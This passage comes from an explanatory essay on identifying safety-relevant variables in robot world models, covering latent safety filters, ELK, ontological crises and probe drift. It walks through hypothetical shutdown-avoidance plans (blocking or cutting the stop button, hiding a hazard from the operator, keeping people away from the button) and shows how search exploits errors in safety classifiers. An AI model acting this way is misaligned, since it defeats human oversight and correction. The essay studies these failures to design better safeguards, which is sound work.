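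The scientists then ask why the model produces the pattern so often. Treating all cells as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better explanation adds a sequence of events in which a glider's five cells appear at the start, nothing blocks their path, and they reach A and then B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, much closer to the observed rate.

When sensors A and B both fire in a new recording, a program can check whether the explanation, that one glider passed both, holds inside the model. If one glider passed A and a different one passed B, the readings are the same, but the explanation doesn't apply. The scientists can therefore detect gliders without having labelled one or knowing what one looks like.

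The same idea could apply to the stop button. In the recordings, the motors usually stop right after someone presses it. If the world model uses features that represent the wire to predict this, an explanation of the pattern would include those features. Suppose the robot considers a plan in which someone presses the button and the motors stop only because the battery is flat. The sensor readings would look normal, but the usual explanation would not apply. However, if every wire in the training data was intact, the model could predict the stop directly from the press, and the explanation wouldn't include the wire.

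ARC also acknowledges that a glider produced by an unusual mechanism would count as an anomaly, because the explanation includes how gliders normally form. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider itself, but isn't sure this works. Another problem is that every new situation has some feature that was rare in training. An explanation that explicitly excludes this feature still accounts for nearly all the training data, so a careless search for explanations would flag every new situation as an anomaly.

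ARC now works mostly on an earlier step, explaining the behavior of neural networks at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's account, describes algorithms that estimate a network's average output from its weights instead of from sample runs. For networks with random weights, one such algorithm is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the estimates miss, and the researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of this kind. Work on detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, as the glider detector does, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet stated the problem as a precise mathematical conjecture.

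Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior. He considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning this within six to twelve months.

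### A planner without language

The vault AI's predictor has no language ability, so the original ELK problem applies almost unchanged to a robot with a latent world model. Each head that engineers use for grounding is in effect a reporter that answers one question, and it has the same ambiguity. If the labels for a wire head come from the lamp, the head may learn to report the state of the lamp rather than the wire.

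A robot trained on video and motor commands, without language, is less likely to fail by learning an elaborate human simulator, because it has little material from which to learn how people reason. But for one narrow question, the evaluator may be as simple as a lamp, which the robot can imitate without understanding people. An engineer who wants answers to open-ended questions could connect a language model to the latent state, but that would bring back the elaborate simulator, because a language model has learned a great deal about what people would conclude from a video.

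Establishing what a planner without language knows is also harder. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only if the model understands the question and has the right answer. One sufficient sign of understanding is being able to predict how people would answer almost any question about the terms involved, which a robot's world model can't do. The remaining evidence is whether, when the wire changes, the model's predictions change as the world does.

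The Jacobian lens can't transfer directly, because it depends on a vocabulary. An engineer could compute the same average derivative for some other output, such as the predicted stop signal $d=bw$. If the model has learned this relation and represents $b$ and $w$ smoothly, the effect of the wire on the prediction is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial w}=b.$$

If someone presses the button in 1% of situations, the average effect is only 0.01, and the lens would barely detect the wire. Averaging only over situations in which someone presses the button would raise the effect to 1. The engineer would still have to know which output depends on the wire and under what conditions, and the method would find nothing if the model ignored the wire. She would also have no ready-made list of words for checking that the direction she found represents the wire and not, for example, the charge in the battery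 that powers the signal.

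## Is it enough to identify a few safety-relevant variables?

An engineer can keep the warehouse robot from hitting people without knowing what all 192 numbers in its latent state mean. The engineer only needs one function of those numbers that is negative whenever the robot is about to hit someone. Partial identification means locating a few variables like this and leaving the rest of the latent state uninterpreted. It requires much less than translating the whole ontology, and roboticists already build systems that rely on it.

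### How a latent safety filter works

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. That rule would be very hard to write in terms of the positions of the bag and the sweets, but anyone can see in a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. They labelled images accordingly and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the latent states of a world model, with positive outputs for safe states and negative outputs for failures.

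On its own, the classifier reacts too late. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall whatever it does next, even if none has fallen yet. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. It assigns each state a safety value,

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\Big\},$$

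which is the worst classifier output the robot will encounter from that state on if it acts as safely as it can.

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a stack of parcels. The classifier gives 1 for a steady stack, 0.5 for a leaning one and −1 for a fallen one. A leaning stack will fall whatever the robot does, so its value is $\min\{0.5,-1\}=-1$, although the classifier rates it as safe. A steady stack stays steady if the robot drives slowly. For that state the equation reads $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which is true of many different values. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this by adding a discount factor:

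$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\Big\}.$$

This version has one solution. With $\gamma=0.9$, the steady stack has a value of 1, the leaning stack −0.85 and the fallen stack −1.

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns $V$ and a fallback policy from rollouts inside the world model. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest safety value. When the robot is operating, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. In theory the threshold could be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors.

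They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the exact answer. Working from images, the filter kept the car safe in 240 of 250 trials that began in states where safety was possible. A version with access to the true state did so in 246. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, the share of runs in which a block toppled fell from 36% to 20%. On the real arm, the filter cut a badly trained policy's spills by 63.6%, although about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still ended in a spill.

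Nobody had to locate the bag, its opening or the sweets in the latent state, and the same filter worked for a human operator and for two trained policies. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set the constraint at run time with an image. An engineer could supply a picture of the robot moving while the stop button is down, though it would also show the lighting, the parcels and everything else in the scene.

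Nakamura and colleagues warn that the robot tries to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". When they trained the world model on data in which the car never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. That error made the filter too cautious, but a missing variable can also make a filter classify unsafe states as safe.

### The wax and rice experiments

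Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with two kitchen tasks. In one, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. The arm kept the pan on the hotplate unless a filter made it lift the pan. One filter used a world model trained on ordinary camera images, and another used a model that also received infrared images. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The camera-only filter failed to prevent burning in 85% of trials.

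Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't show whether the system is currently violating the constraint. In this case, they show melting but not temperature.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. A camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice, which is a prediction gap. The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and let the arm pour without intervening. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received touch-sensor readings made that mistake only once.

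A simulated version of the wax task shows how a filter can make things worse. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, and the camera shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. A filter with infrared images learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated, but the camera-only filter learned to stay inside, where the damage never became visible. A cut wire could cause the same problem in the warehouse, because it becomes visible only when someone presses the button and the robot keeps moving. A filter trained to avoid that sight could learn to keep people away from the button.

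Ordinary accuracy gives little warning of an estimation gap. If one image in ten shows overheated wax, a probe that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate and provides no information. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$,

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes. Balanced accuracy, also shown here, gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight.

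| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 87.0% | 62.6% | 22.1% |
| Wax, infrared | 96.9% | 98.3% | 80.1% |
| Rice, camera | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Rice, touch | 83.8% | 68.7% | 22.1% |

The information measure detects the problem with the wax but not the one with the rice, because the camera can recognize a spill that has already happened. Kim and colleagues tested for a prediction gap by running each world model forward for 16 steps and checking whether it predicted the safety label correctly. Even then, the two rice models had almost identical F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms), 0.988 and 0.991. The difference was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the camera-only model was right in about 25% of those.

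To make the camera-only robots safer, Kim and colleagues then trained a world model for the wax task that received only camera images but had to reconstruct infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the camera images still contained no more information about temperature, so the filter had learned to lift the pan but not when to do it. It intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Every trial required a lift, so a filter that always lifted the pan immediately would also have scored 100%.

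For the rice, they used conformal calibration to adjust the threshold at which the robot refuses to pour. This method uses known failures to set the threshold so that the chance of missing a new failure of the same kind is no higher than a chosen level. From 50 recorded spills and a target of 12%, they obtained a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both then spilled in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the robot with touch poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%. The camera-only robot became safer by refusing to pour in most trials, whether the bottle was full or empty.

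### What the latent state can leave out

Some missing variables do little harm. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, worked out when a filter can tolerate one. In their example, the encoder keeps a variable $x_1$ and drops another, $x_2$. Suppose that $x_1$ stays at 0, that $x_2$ changes over time as $x_2(t)=x_2(0)\,e^{-at}$, and that the situation is safe as long as

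$$h=1-x_1-x_2\ge 0.$$

If $a=1$, the hidden variable fades. A starting value of 0.01 never brings $h$ below 0.99, so a small safety margin is enough. If $a=-1$, the hidden variable grows. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 1.48 after five time units, and $h$ falls to −0.48. If it starts at 0, $h$ stays at 1. The latent state is the same throughout for both starting values, so nothing computed from it can distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one. The model predicts $x_1$ perfectly, so checking its predictions won't reveal the problem.

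When the hidden variables stay within limits, Mootz and colleagues prove that

$$h\ge-\Big(\frac{L\gamma_m}{\alpha}+D\Big).$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the largest error in the latent dynamics, $L$ describes how steep the learned safety function is, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the controller may let it fall, and $D$ is the largest drop in true safety among states that share a latent state. To keep $h$ above zero, an engineer has to build the whole margin into the filter.

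In the earlier four-state example, the state where the robot works with a dead button had a utility of −1, and the state where it ignores a press had −10. If one latent state represents both, $D$ is 9, and a cautious filter has to treat that latent state as the worse of the two. If the latent state never encodes whether the wire is intact, the filter must always treat the wire as cut, and the robot will never move.

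### From spills to shutdown

A spill is a single event that a person can recognize in a picture. Corrigibility concerns everything a robot could do to avoid being stopped, and a planning agent looks for the best of these options. Suppose that the robot will stack ten parcels if nobody interferes, but that there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button before it starts. It maximizes the expected number of parcels and has these options:

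| Plan | Expected parcels | What a penalty would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Block the button with a pallet | 9.5 | Access to the button |
| Cut the wire | 9 | The wire |
| Hide a damaged shelf from the operator, so that she is less likely to press | 8 | What the operator can see and what she concludes |
| Pass the parcels to a second robot that the button doesn't stop | 7 | What other machines are doing |
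| Work normally | 5 | Nothing |

If the engineer puts a large penalty on blocking the button, the robot cuts the wire instead. If she penalizes that too, it hides the shelf. She needs four penalties to make normal work the best option, and they cover only the plans she has thought of. Holtman's example of threatening people to get their help shows that the robot can also have indirect reasons to interfere with the button.

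Causal influence diagrams, the graphs used in the impossibility theorem about honest reporting, give a way to list the variables that might matter. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an agent can gain from controlling a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a converse: for every such path, there is at least one model with the same arrows in which the agent does have an incentive to control the variable. In the warehouse, these are some of the paths:

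- action → access to the button → press → motor power → parcels
- action → wire → motor power → parcels
- action → what the operator sees → her judgement → press → motor power → parcels

The list grows in two ways. Each cause of a press, such as the operator's eyesight or her trust in the robot, adds a variable further back along a path. Each substitute for the robot's own work, such as the second robot, adds a new path. A path only means that an incentive is possible, so some of these variables may not matter.

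But a variable can also need protection when the robot gains nothing from controlling it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes what an agent intends from what it has an incentive to control, and neither concept covers accidents. Under utility indifference, normal work is the best plan in the table, but the robot will still cut its wire to take a shortcut.

The engineer could instead train one classifier for "the operator can stop the robot". This replaces a long list of variables with one output, but the labeled examples still have to cover every way the statement can become false. If the wire was intact in every drill, training did not require the classifier to detect a broken one. The number of outputs is therefore a poor measure of how much the engineer has to identify.

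Some of these variables are hard even to penalize. It isn't obvious which states of the operator's judgement are bad, since an honest warning from the robot also changes her mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes that the agent should not use such a "delicate" variable as a means to an end. In its example, a person is standing on a short path, and an ordinary agent pushes him into the river to get past. The modified agent evaluates its plans as if he stayed on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way round. The designer doesn't have to decide how bad each state of the variable is, but still has to find the variable in the world model to hold it fixed.

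It is sometimes easier to remove an arrow from the real warehouse. If the wire runs through a steel pipe that the robot can't open, none of the robot's actions can cut it, and the engineer no longer needs to find the wire in the latent state. The engineer can't shield the operator's judgement in a similar way, because the operator has to observe the robot to supervise it.

### What search does to a classifier

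Suppose the engineer has trained a classifier that recognizes every relevant kind of interference and wrongly passes only 0.1% of unsafe plans. If the planner considers $n$ unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

For 1,000 plans, the chance is about 63%. The standard planner for LeWorldModel and several similar systems samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. If all 9,000 were unsafe, the chance would be 99.99%.

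The calculation is only a rough guide. Most candidate plans are probably harmless, and similar plans tend to produce similar errors, which lowers the chance that a bad plan passes. A bad plan that passes also matters only if the robot chooses it. But the planner searches near its best-scoring plans, so if a model error gives a bad plan a high score, the search moves towards it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect. They ran the planner on released world models and carried out its current best plan in the simulator after every round of search. In a task where an agent must get through a door in a wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in some round.

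Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%. The model's predictions gave little sign of which plans would fail. On the wall task, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. No other measure based on predictions scored above 0.63 on either task they examined.

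The wall task exaggerates the problem because its training data contained an error. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected data, the share of solved problems that the planner lost fell from 52% to 5%. But the model's validation error had been normal before the correction, so an engineer relying on that measure would have missed the flaw that the planner exploited.

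These were failures to reach a goal, and none of the planners had a safety classifier. But a guardrail in LeCun's design is part of the cost the planner minimizes, so search would put the same pressure on it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports a similar problem in planners that adjust actions by gradient descent on the cost. The search drives the model into parts of the latent space it rarely or never encountered in training, where its errors are large.

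A low average error on test data doesn't rule out flaws like these. The margins in the proof by Mootz and colleagues, like Nayebi's bounds, depend on the largest error instead.

### Thresholds, sensors and limits on search

The engineer could make the classifier stricter. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 independent unsafe plans passes below 1%, the error rate must be about 1 in 100,000. Conformal calibration can achieve this rate in principle, but a useful threshold for an error rate of $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta-1$ examples of failures, which here means 99,999. It is feasible to collect that many spills in a simulator, but not that many real attempts to disable a stop button.

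The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of hazard. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) showed the consequences in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and one movable block. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazardous actions. The filter that used the planner's latent state met the target overall, at 1.8%, but accepted 15.3% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model had dropped it. When they moved the block in 600 scenes so that the same action was safe in one version and hazardous in the other, the filter failed to separate any of the pairs.

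A stop button could easily be in the same situation as that block. If tampering with the button makes up 1% of all hazards, a filter could accept every case of tampering and still meet a 2% target. The engineer could calibrate on tampering alone, which requires at least 49 examples for a 2% target and 999 for 0.1%.

Mootz and colleagues also trained a small separate encoder on the safety labels alone and left the planner's world model unchanged. The resulting filter accepted 2.9% of block hazards and separated 86% of the pairs. It refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the filter on the planner's latent state, and the ball reached its goal in 72% of runs instead of 39%. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped very little. An engineer who needs only a few variables may therefore do better to read them from the camera with a dedicated network than to look for them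 in the planner's latent state. But that network evaluates only what the camera shows now and the next action, so a guardrail on states many steps ahead would still depend on the world model.

Conformal calibration also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The maze filters were calibrated on random actions, and a planner's actions aren't random. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

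Other methods try to detect when the model is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats an action as unsafe when the model is too uncertain about its result, and measures that uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that predictors can agree and all be wrong. They placed a slippery zone in a driving simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement among the predictors stayed low, and the car crashed.

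Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of what the camera then shows. It considers a wider range of latent states around the next prediction when recent errors are larger, and acts on the lowest safety value in that range. This prevented the crash. The filter's theorem limits the share of time steps in which the prediction error falls outside the range. If that share is 5%, the error may still be too large in 50 steps out of 1,000, and the robot can cut a wire in one step. The filter also detects an error only after the action, which helps it adjust to a slippery floor but may be too late to prevent irreversible damage.

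A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent classifiers that each pass 0.1% of unsafe plans will both pass one in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe plans gets through falls from 63% to 0.1%. If the second classifier passes a tenth of the plans that fool the first, the chance is 9.5%. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share errors, whereas an infrared camera measures something that an ordinary camera can't. In the warehouse, a circuit that sends a weak test current through the wire would measure $w$ directly. Its readings would also label every recording, so the engineer could train a readout of $w$ for predicted states.

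Limiting the search gives the planner fewer chances to find a classifier error. With 100 unsafe plans instead of 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is 9.5%. The engineer can also leave the classifier out of the planner's objective and use it only to check the chosen plan, as latent safety filters do. The planner then doesn't select for plans that fool the classifier, although it may get more attempts if it can propose a new plan after every refusal.

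But on the wall task, stopping after 11 rounds only kept the success rate at 56%. Tian and colleagues got further by training a small network to estimate which actions would have produced the predicted states, then penalizing plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. The success rate rose to 76% after all 30 rounds, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 10%. The check catches plans that are inconsistent with the model's predictions, so a plan to cut a wire can pass if the model consistently represents a cut wire as an intact one.

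### The guarantees that a few variables support

With these methods, an engineer can get a statistical guarantee that, for one well-defined hazard, the filter will accept no more than a chosen share of hazardous actions. She needs reliable labels, enough examples of the hazard, and real cases that resemble them. The theorem holds even if the sensors can't detect the hazard, but the filter will then refuse many safe actions. To turn this into a guarantee about the robot's behavior, she also needs a fallback that is safe from every state the filter allows. For the arm holding the wax, the fallback had to be learned. For a slow warehouse robot, cutting motor power is usually enough, but not when the robot is holding a parcel above someone's head.

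A guarantee that holds for every plan requires bounds on the model's largest error and on the differences in safety that the latent state does not capture. An engineer might establish these bounds for a machine with a few known moving parts, but nobody can currently do so for a large network trained on video.

For corrigibility, as long as the robot keeps doing the kind of work on which the engineer calibrated the filter, partial identification can support the claim that it stops when the signal arrives and rarely damages the labelled parts of the stop system. Partial identification can't establish that the robot has no reason to look for other ways to avoid shutdown. That depends on the robot's objective, and a planner that gains from avoiding shutdown will favor whichever method the labels don't cover.

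## Does an identified variable stay identified as the model goes on learning?

A latent safety filter reads one version of a world model. If the robot keeps learning, the next version may represent the stop button differently, and a readout fitted to the earlier version may give a different result for the same scene. Many current systems don't keep learning once they are in use. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), MuZero and V-JEPA 2 were not proposed as continual learners, although Continual-Dreamer extends its world model over a sequence of environments. But developers also release updates, and a world model can change at every step during training. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), Dreamer follows each update of its world model by updating its policy and value networks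 on the new latent states. This procedure does not update a probe that an engineer fitted separately.

### When the old states disappear

De Blanc argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that when an agent replaces its model, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can't calculate its utility until someone translates the goal into the terms of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the crisis but give the agent a reason to tamper with the sensors, as with the diamond maximizer.

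His procedure applies to models with finitely many states. A table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state after each action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probabilities of each observation. The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ in the other direction. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U\circ\phi$, which assigns each new state the average old utility under its distribution.

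Good maps let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, apply the old table and translate the result back. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the aim is

$$\psi T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad \phi T_1^x\psi\approx T_0^x,\qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1,\qquad A_1\psi\approx A_0.$$

De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and adjusts the maps in small steps to reduce the total, without using the names of the states.

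In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs was:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
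| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

For other goals, the middle square gets an arbitrary value. Suppose the warehouse robot uses this corridor, and the engineer gave old square 2 a utility of −10 because a robot parked there blocks the stop button. New square 3 then gets −5.03. The right value is −10 if parking there blocks the button and 0 if it doesn't, but the two models don't contain enough information to determine which. If parking on square 3 gains the robot 6, the total is 0.97 and the robot parks there. The search also found several local optima, so a different random start can produce a different map.

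Averaging also means that no new state can be valued below the worst old one. If the old model contained only normal work, worth 1, and a halted robot, worth 0, a new state in which the robot ignores a press gets a value between 0 and 1. But the engineer gave that state −10 in the earlier four-state example. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and leaves continuous states to others.

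### Changes of detail and changes of context

Some changes to a model are much easier to handle than others. Pärnpuu's (2016) master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in its context.

A change in a model's level of detail is easiest to handle when a bridge law connects the two models, as physics connects heat with the motion of molecules. For the stop button, the law might be that "pressed" means two metal contacts are touching. The change is harder to handle when several lower-level states can produce the same higher-level one, as different patterns of brain activity can produce pain. If the warehouse adds a wireless remote, a rule about metal contacts will miss stops ordered by remote. Pärnpuu thinks the hardest case is a new theory that changes the meaning of existing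 terms, as relativity did with mass, because the agent would have to understand the theories themselves.

When the context changes, the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings or social customs differ. In Pärnpuu's variant of the corridor, the agent moves along the second row of a grid and has to reach the right end. If the first row turns out to be one square longer, it isn't obvious whether the end of the agent's row still counts. A new glove colour in the warehouse is also a change of context, since the button works as before but the hand pressing it looks different.

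When the environment changes, Pärnpuu suggests checking whether the agent achieves its goal better with the old model or the new one, and keeping the better model. But if an update has distorted the measure of success, the thesis acknowledges that the comparison may still give an answer, but a skewed one. The thesis also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of ontological crises, in which an AI that can't comprehend the world at all poses no danger, and one whose utility function has acquired a lot of noise poses the most, because people would struggle to detect the change. Retraining a neural network seems more likely to add noise to a readout than to leave it undefined, since the old probe will still return a number for any vector of the right length.

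### New random seeds

A linear probe reads a variable from the latent state $z$ as $a\cdot z$, where the weights $a$ define a direction in latent space. If developers retrain the model from a different random starting point, the variable may remain readable while its direction changes. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports results for JEPA world models trained from two random seeds. The correlation between a velocity probe's reading and the true velocity was 0.910 and 0.911 on CartPole, and 0.832 and 0.819 on the pendulum. Other measures, such as the error of long predictions, changed more. These results suggest that velocity stays readable after retraining, but they don't show that the first model's probe would work on the second model.

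Theory suggests that it often wouldn't. Klindt and colleagues' theorem determines the latent state only up to a rotation, and a new run can arrive at a different one. In the earlier example with a 30-degree rotation, the readout for a person's distance was $0.866z_1+0.5z_2$. If the next run produces a 120-degree rotation, which has the same loss, then

$$0.866(-0.5s_1-0.866s_2)+0.5(0.866s_1-0.5s_2)=-s_2.$$

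The old distance probe now measures the brightness of the lights, with the sign reversed. If both runs met the conditions of Zheng and colleagues' DSReg, their variables could differ only in order and sign, which would make them much easier to match.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, fitted a linear map between JEPA models trained separately on different views of the same things. The map explained 89% of the variance for pictures of objects from two angles. For ImageNet photographs, different tables in the paper give 87% and 49%. The map only slightly improved the accuracy of a probe from one model when it was used on the other, from 49.6% to 51.7%. One table is still labelled "example template", so these figures need independent confirmation.

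Better evidence comes from agents without world models. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, connected one agent's encoder to a controller from another training run. In a car-racing game, translating the encoder's output with a map fitted to matching observations raised the average score from 175 to 822. In a lunar-landing game, the translated agents did much worse than the originals, perhaps because a slight misalignment can cause a crash. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also found that a single rotation or reflection, fitted to paired images, nearly aligned separately trained image-and-text models.

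### Further training of the same network

Further training may disturb a direction less than training from a new seed does, but there is little evidence from world models. Li and colleagues followed some of their predictors to about 50 passes through the data and found that agreement with a fixed reference model could rise, fall or level off. None of these world-model studies fits a probe, trains the same model further and then tests the old probe on it.

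Researchers have measured this more closely in language models by comparing an old direction with one fitted after more training. The cosine between the two is 1 if they are identical and, in networks this large, near 0 if they are unrelated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies a probe for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tunes a model into 30 personas and refits a probe for true statements. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks the directions of everyday concepts through reinforcement learning, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does so for a direction that separates reasoning from memorization.

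| Study | Further training | Cosine with the earlier direction |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | Between three stages of post-training | At least 0.998 |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | From the base model to post-training | 0.72 and 0.83 (two model sizes) |
| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | Fine-tuning into a persona | About 0.97 |
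| *Capsule Lens* | 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.967 to 0.982 |
| *Beyond Fixed Directions* | Reinforcement learning | 0.45 on average, 0.17 at the lowest |

The two reinforcement learning results differ so much that we can't predict from the type of training alone whether a direction will survive. Layer depth also matters. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the direction hardly moved in the earliest layers and moved most around the middle of the network.

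*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) directly tests whether probes that predict a language model's benchmark performance from its internal state still work after further training. A probe trained at 400,000 steps still scored 0.74 at 2.6 million steps (0.5 is chance). A probe with a different design fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### The orange gloves

A serious error can occur even when the cosine is high. Suppose pressing the button moves the robot's latent state by (1, 0) in two of its coordinates. The engineer's probe reads the first coordinate and reports a press when it exceeds 0.5. The staff then switch to orange gloves, which they wear for the morning button test, so gloves and presses often appear together in the new training data. After retraining, seeing a glove moves the latent state by (0.6, 2.4).

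With the button up and a gloved person in view, the old probe outputs 0.6, which is classified as a press. The correct readout is now $z_1-0.25z_2$, which gives 1 for a press and $0.6-0.6=0$ for a glove. The cosine between its direction and the old one is 0.97, about the same as for the persona probes. The old probe still fails because the glove changes the latent state much more than the button does.

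If the guardrail penalizes the robot for moving by 10 times the reading, then moving near a gloved person brings a penalty of 6. The planner can avoid that penalty by keeping gloved people, who might need to stop the robot, out of the camera's view. If a glove instead shifts the first coordinate by −0.6, a press by a gloved hand reads 0.4 and the guardrail ignores it. Someone would probably notice a robot that keeps stopping for no reason, but a missed press could go unnoticed until somebody needs the button.

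### Identifying the button again

After each update, the engineer can pass her stored, labelled recordings through the new encoder and fit a new probe. This takes little work, but the old recordings contain no orange gloves. If nothing else moves the second coordinate, it stays at 0 in all of them, and any weight the probe gives it fits equally well. So she needs new recordings of gloved people with the button both up and down. The stop signal $d$ can supply the button's labels, but somebody has to test the wire again.

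She can save labels by fitting a linear map $W$ from old latent states to new ones, since she can pass the same images through both encoders. The new weights are then $W^{-\top}a$, because

$$a\cdot z_{\text{old}}=(W^{-\top}a)\cdot z_{\text{new}}\quad\text{if } z_{\text{new}}=Wz_{\text{old}}.$$

*Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) applies a similar idea in the opposite direction, mapping a new model's vectors into the old model's coordinates for image and text search. If the images include gloves and the old model handled them correctly, the translated probe will not respond to gloves either. It will also repeat the old probe's mistakes.

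Two warning signs of a bad map are a large error on images that the engineer didn't use to fit it and a high condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that $W$ stretches any direction. In Zhang and colleagues' Social-JEPA tests, mismatching 10% of the image pairs raised the condition number from 1.7 to 14.4, and mismatching 30% raised it to 138. Neither sign is sensitive to errors involving a button that people rarely press, so the engineer also has to test the new probe on labelled presses that she kept out of the fitting. She should include predicted states in this test, because the update may have changed the dynamics as well as the encoder.

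Refitting a probe is harder to trust if the probe's score is part of the training loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes language models against probes for harmful and dishonest output. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour continues, so it also tests refitting the probes during training and replacing them with new ones after each update.

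### Holding the button in place

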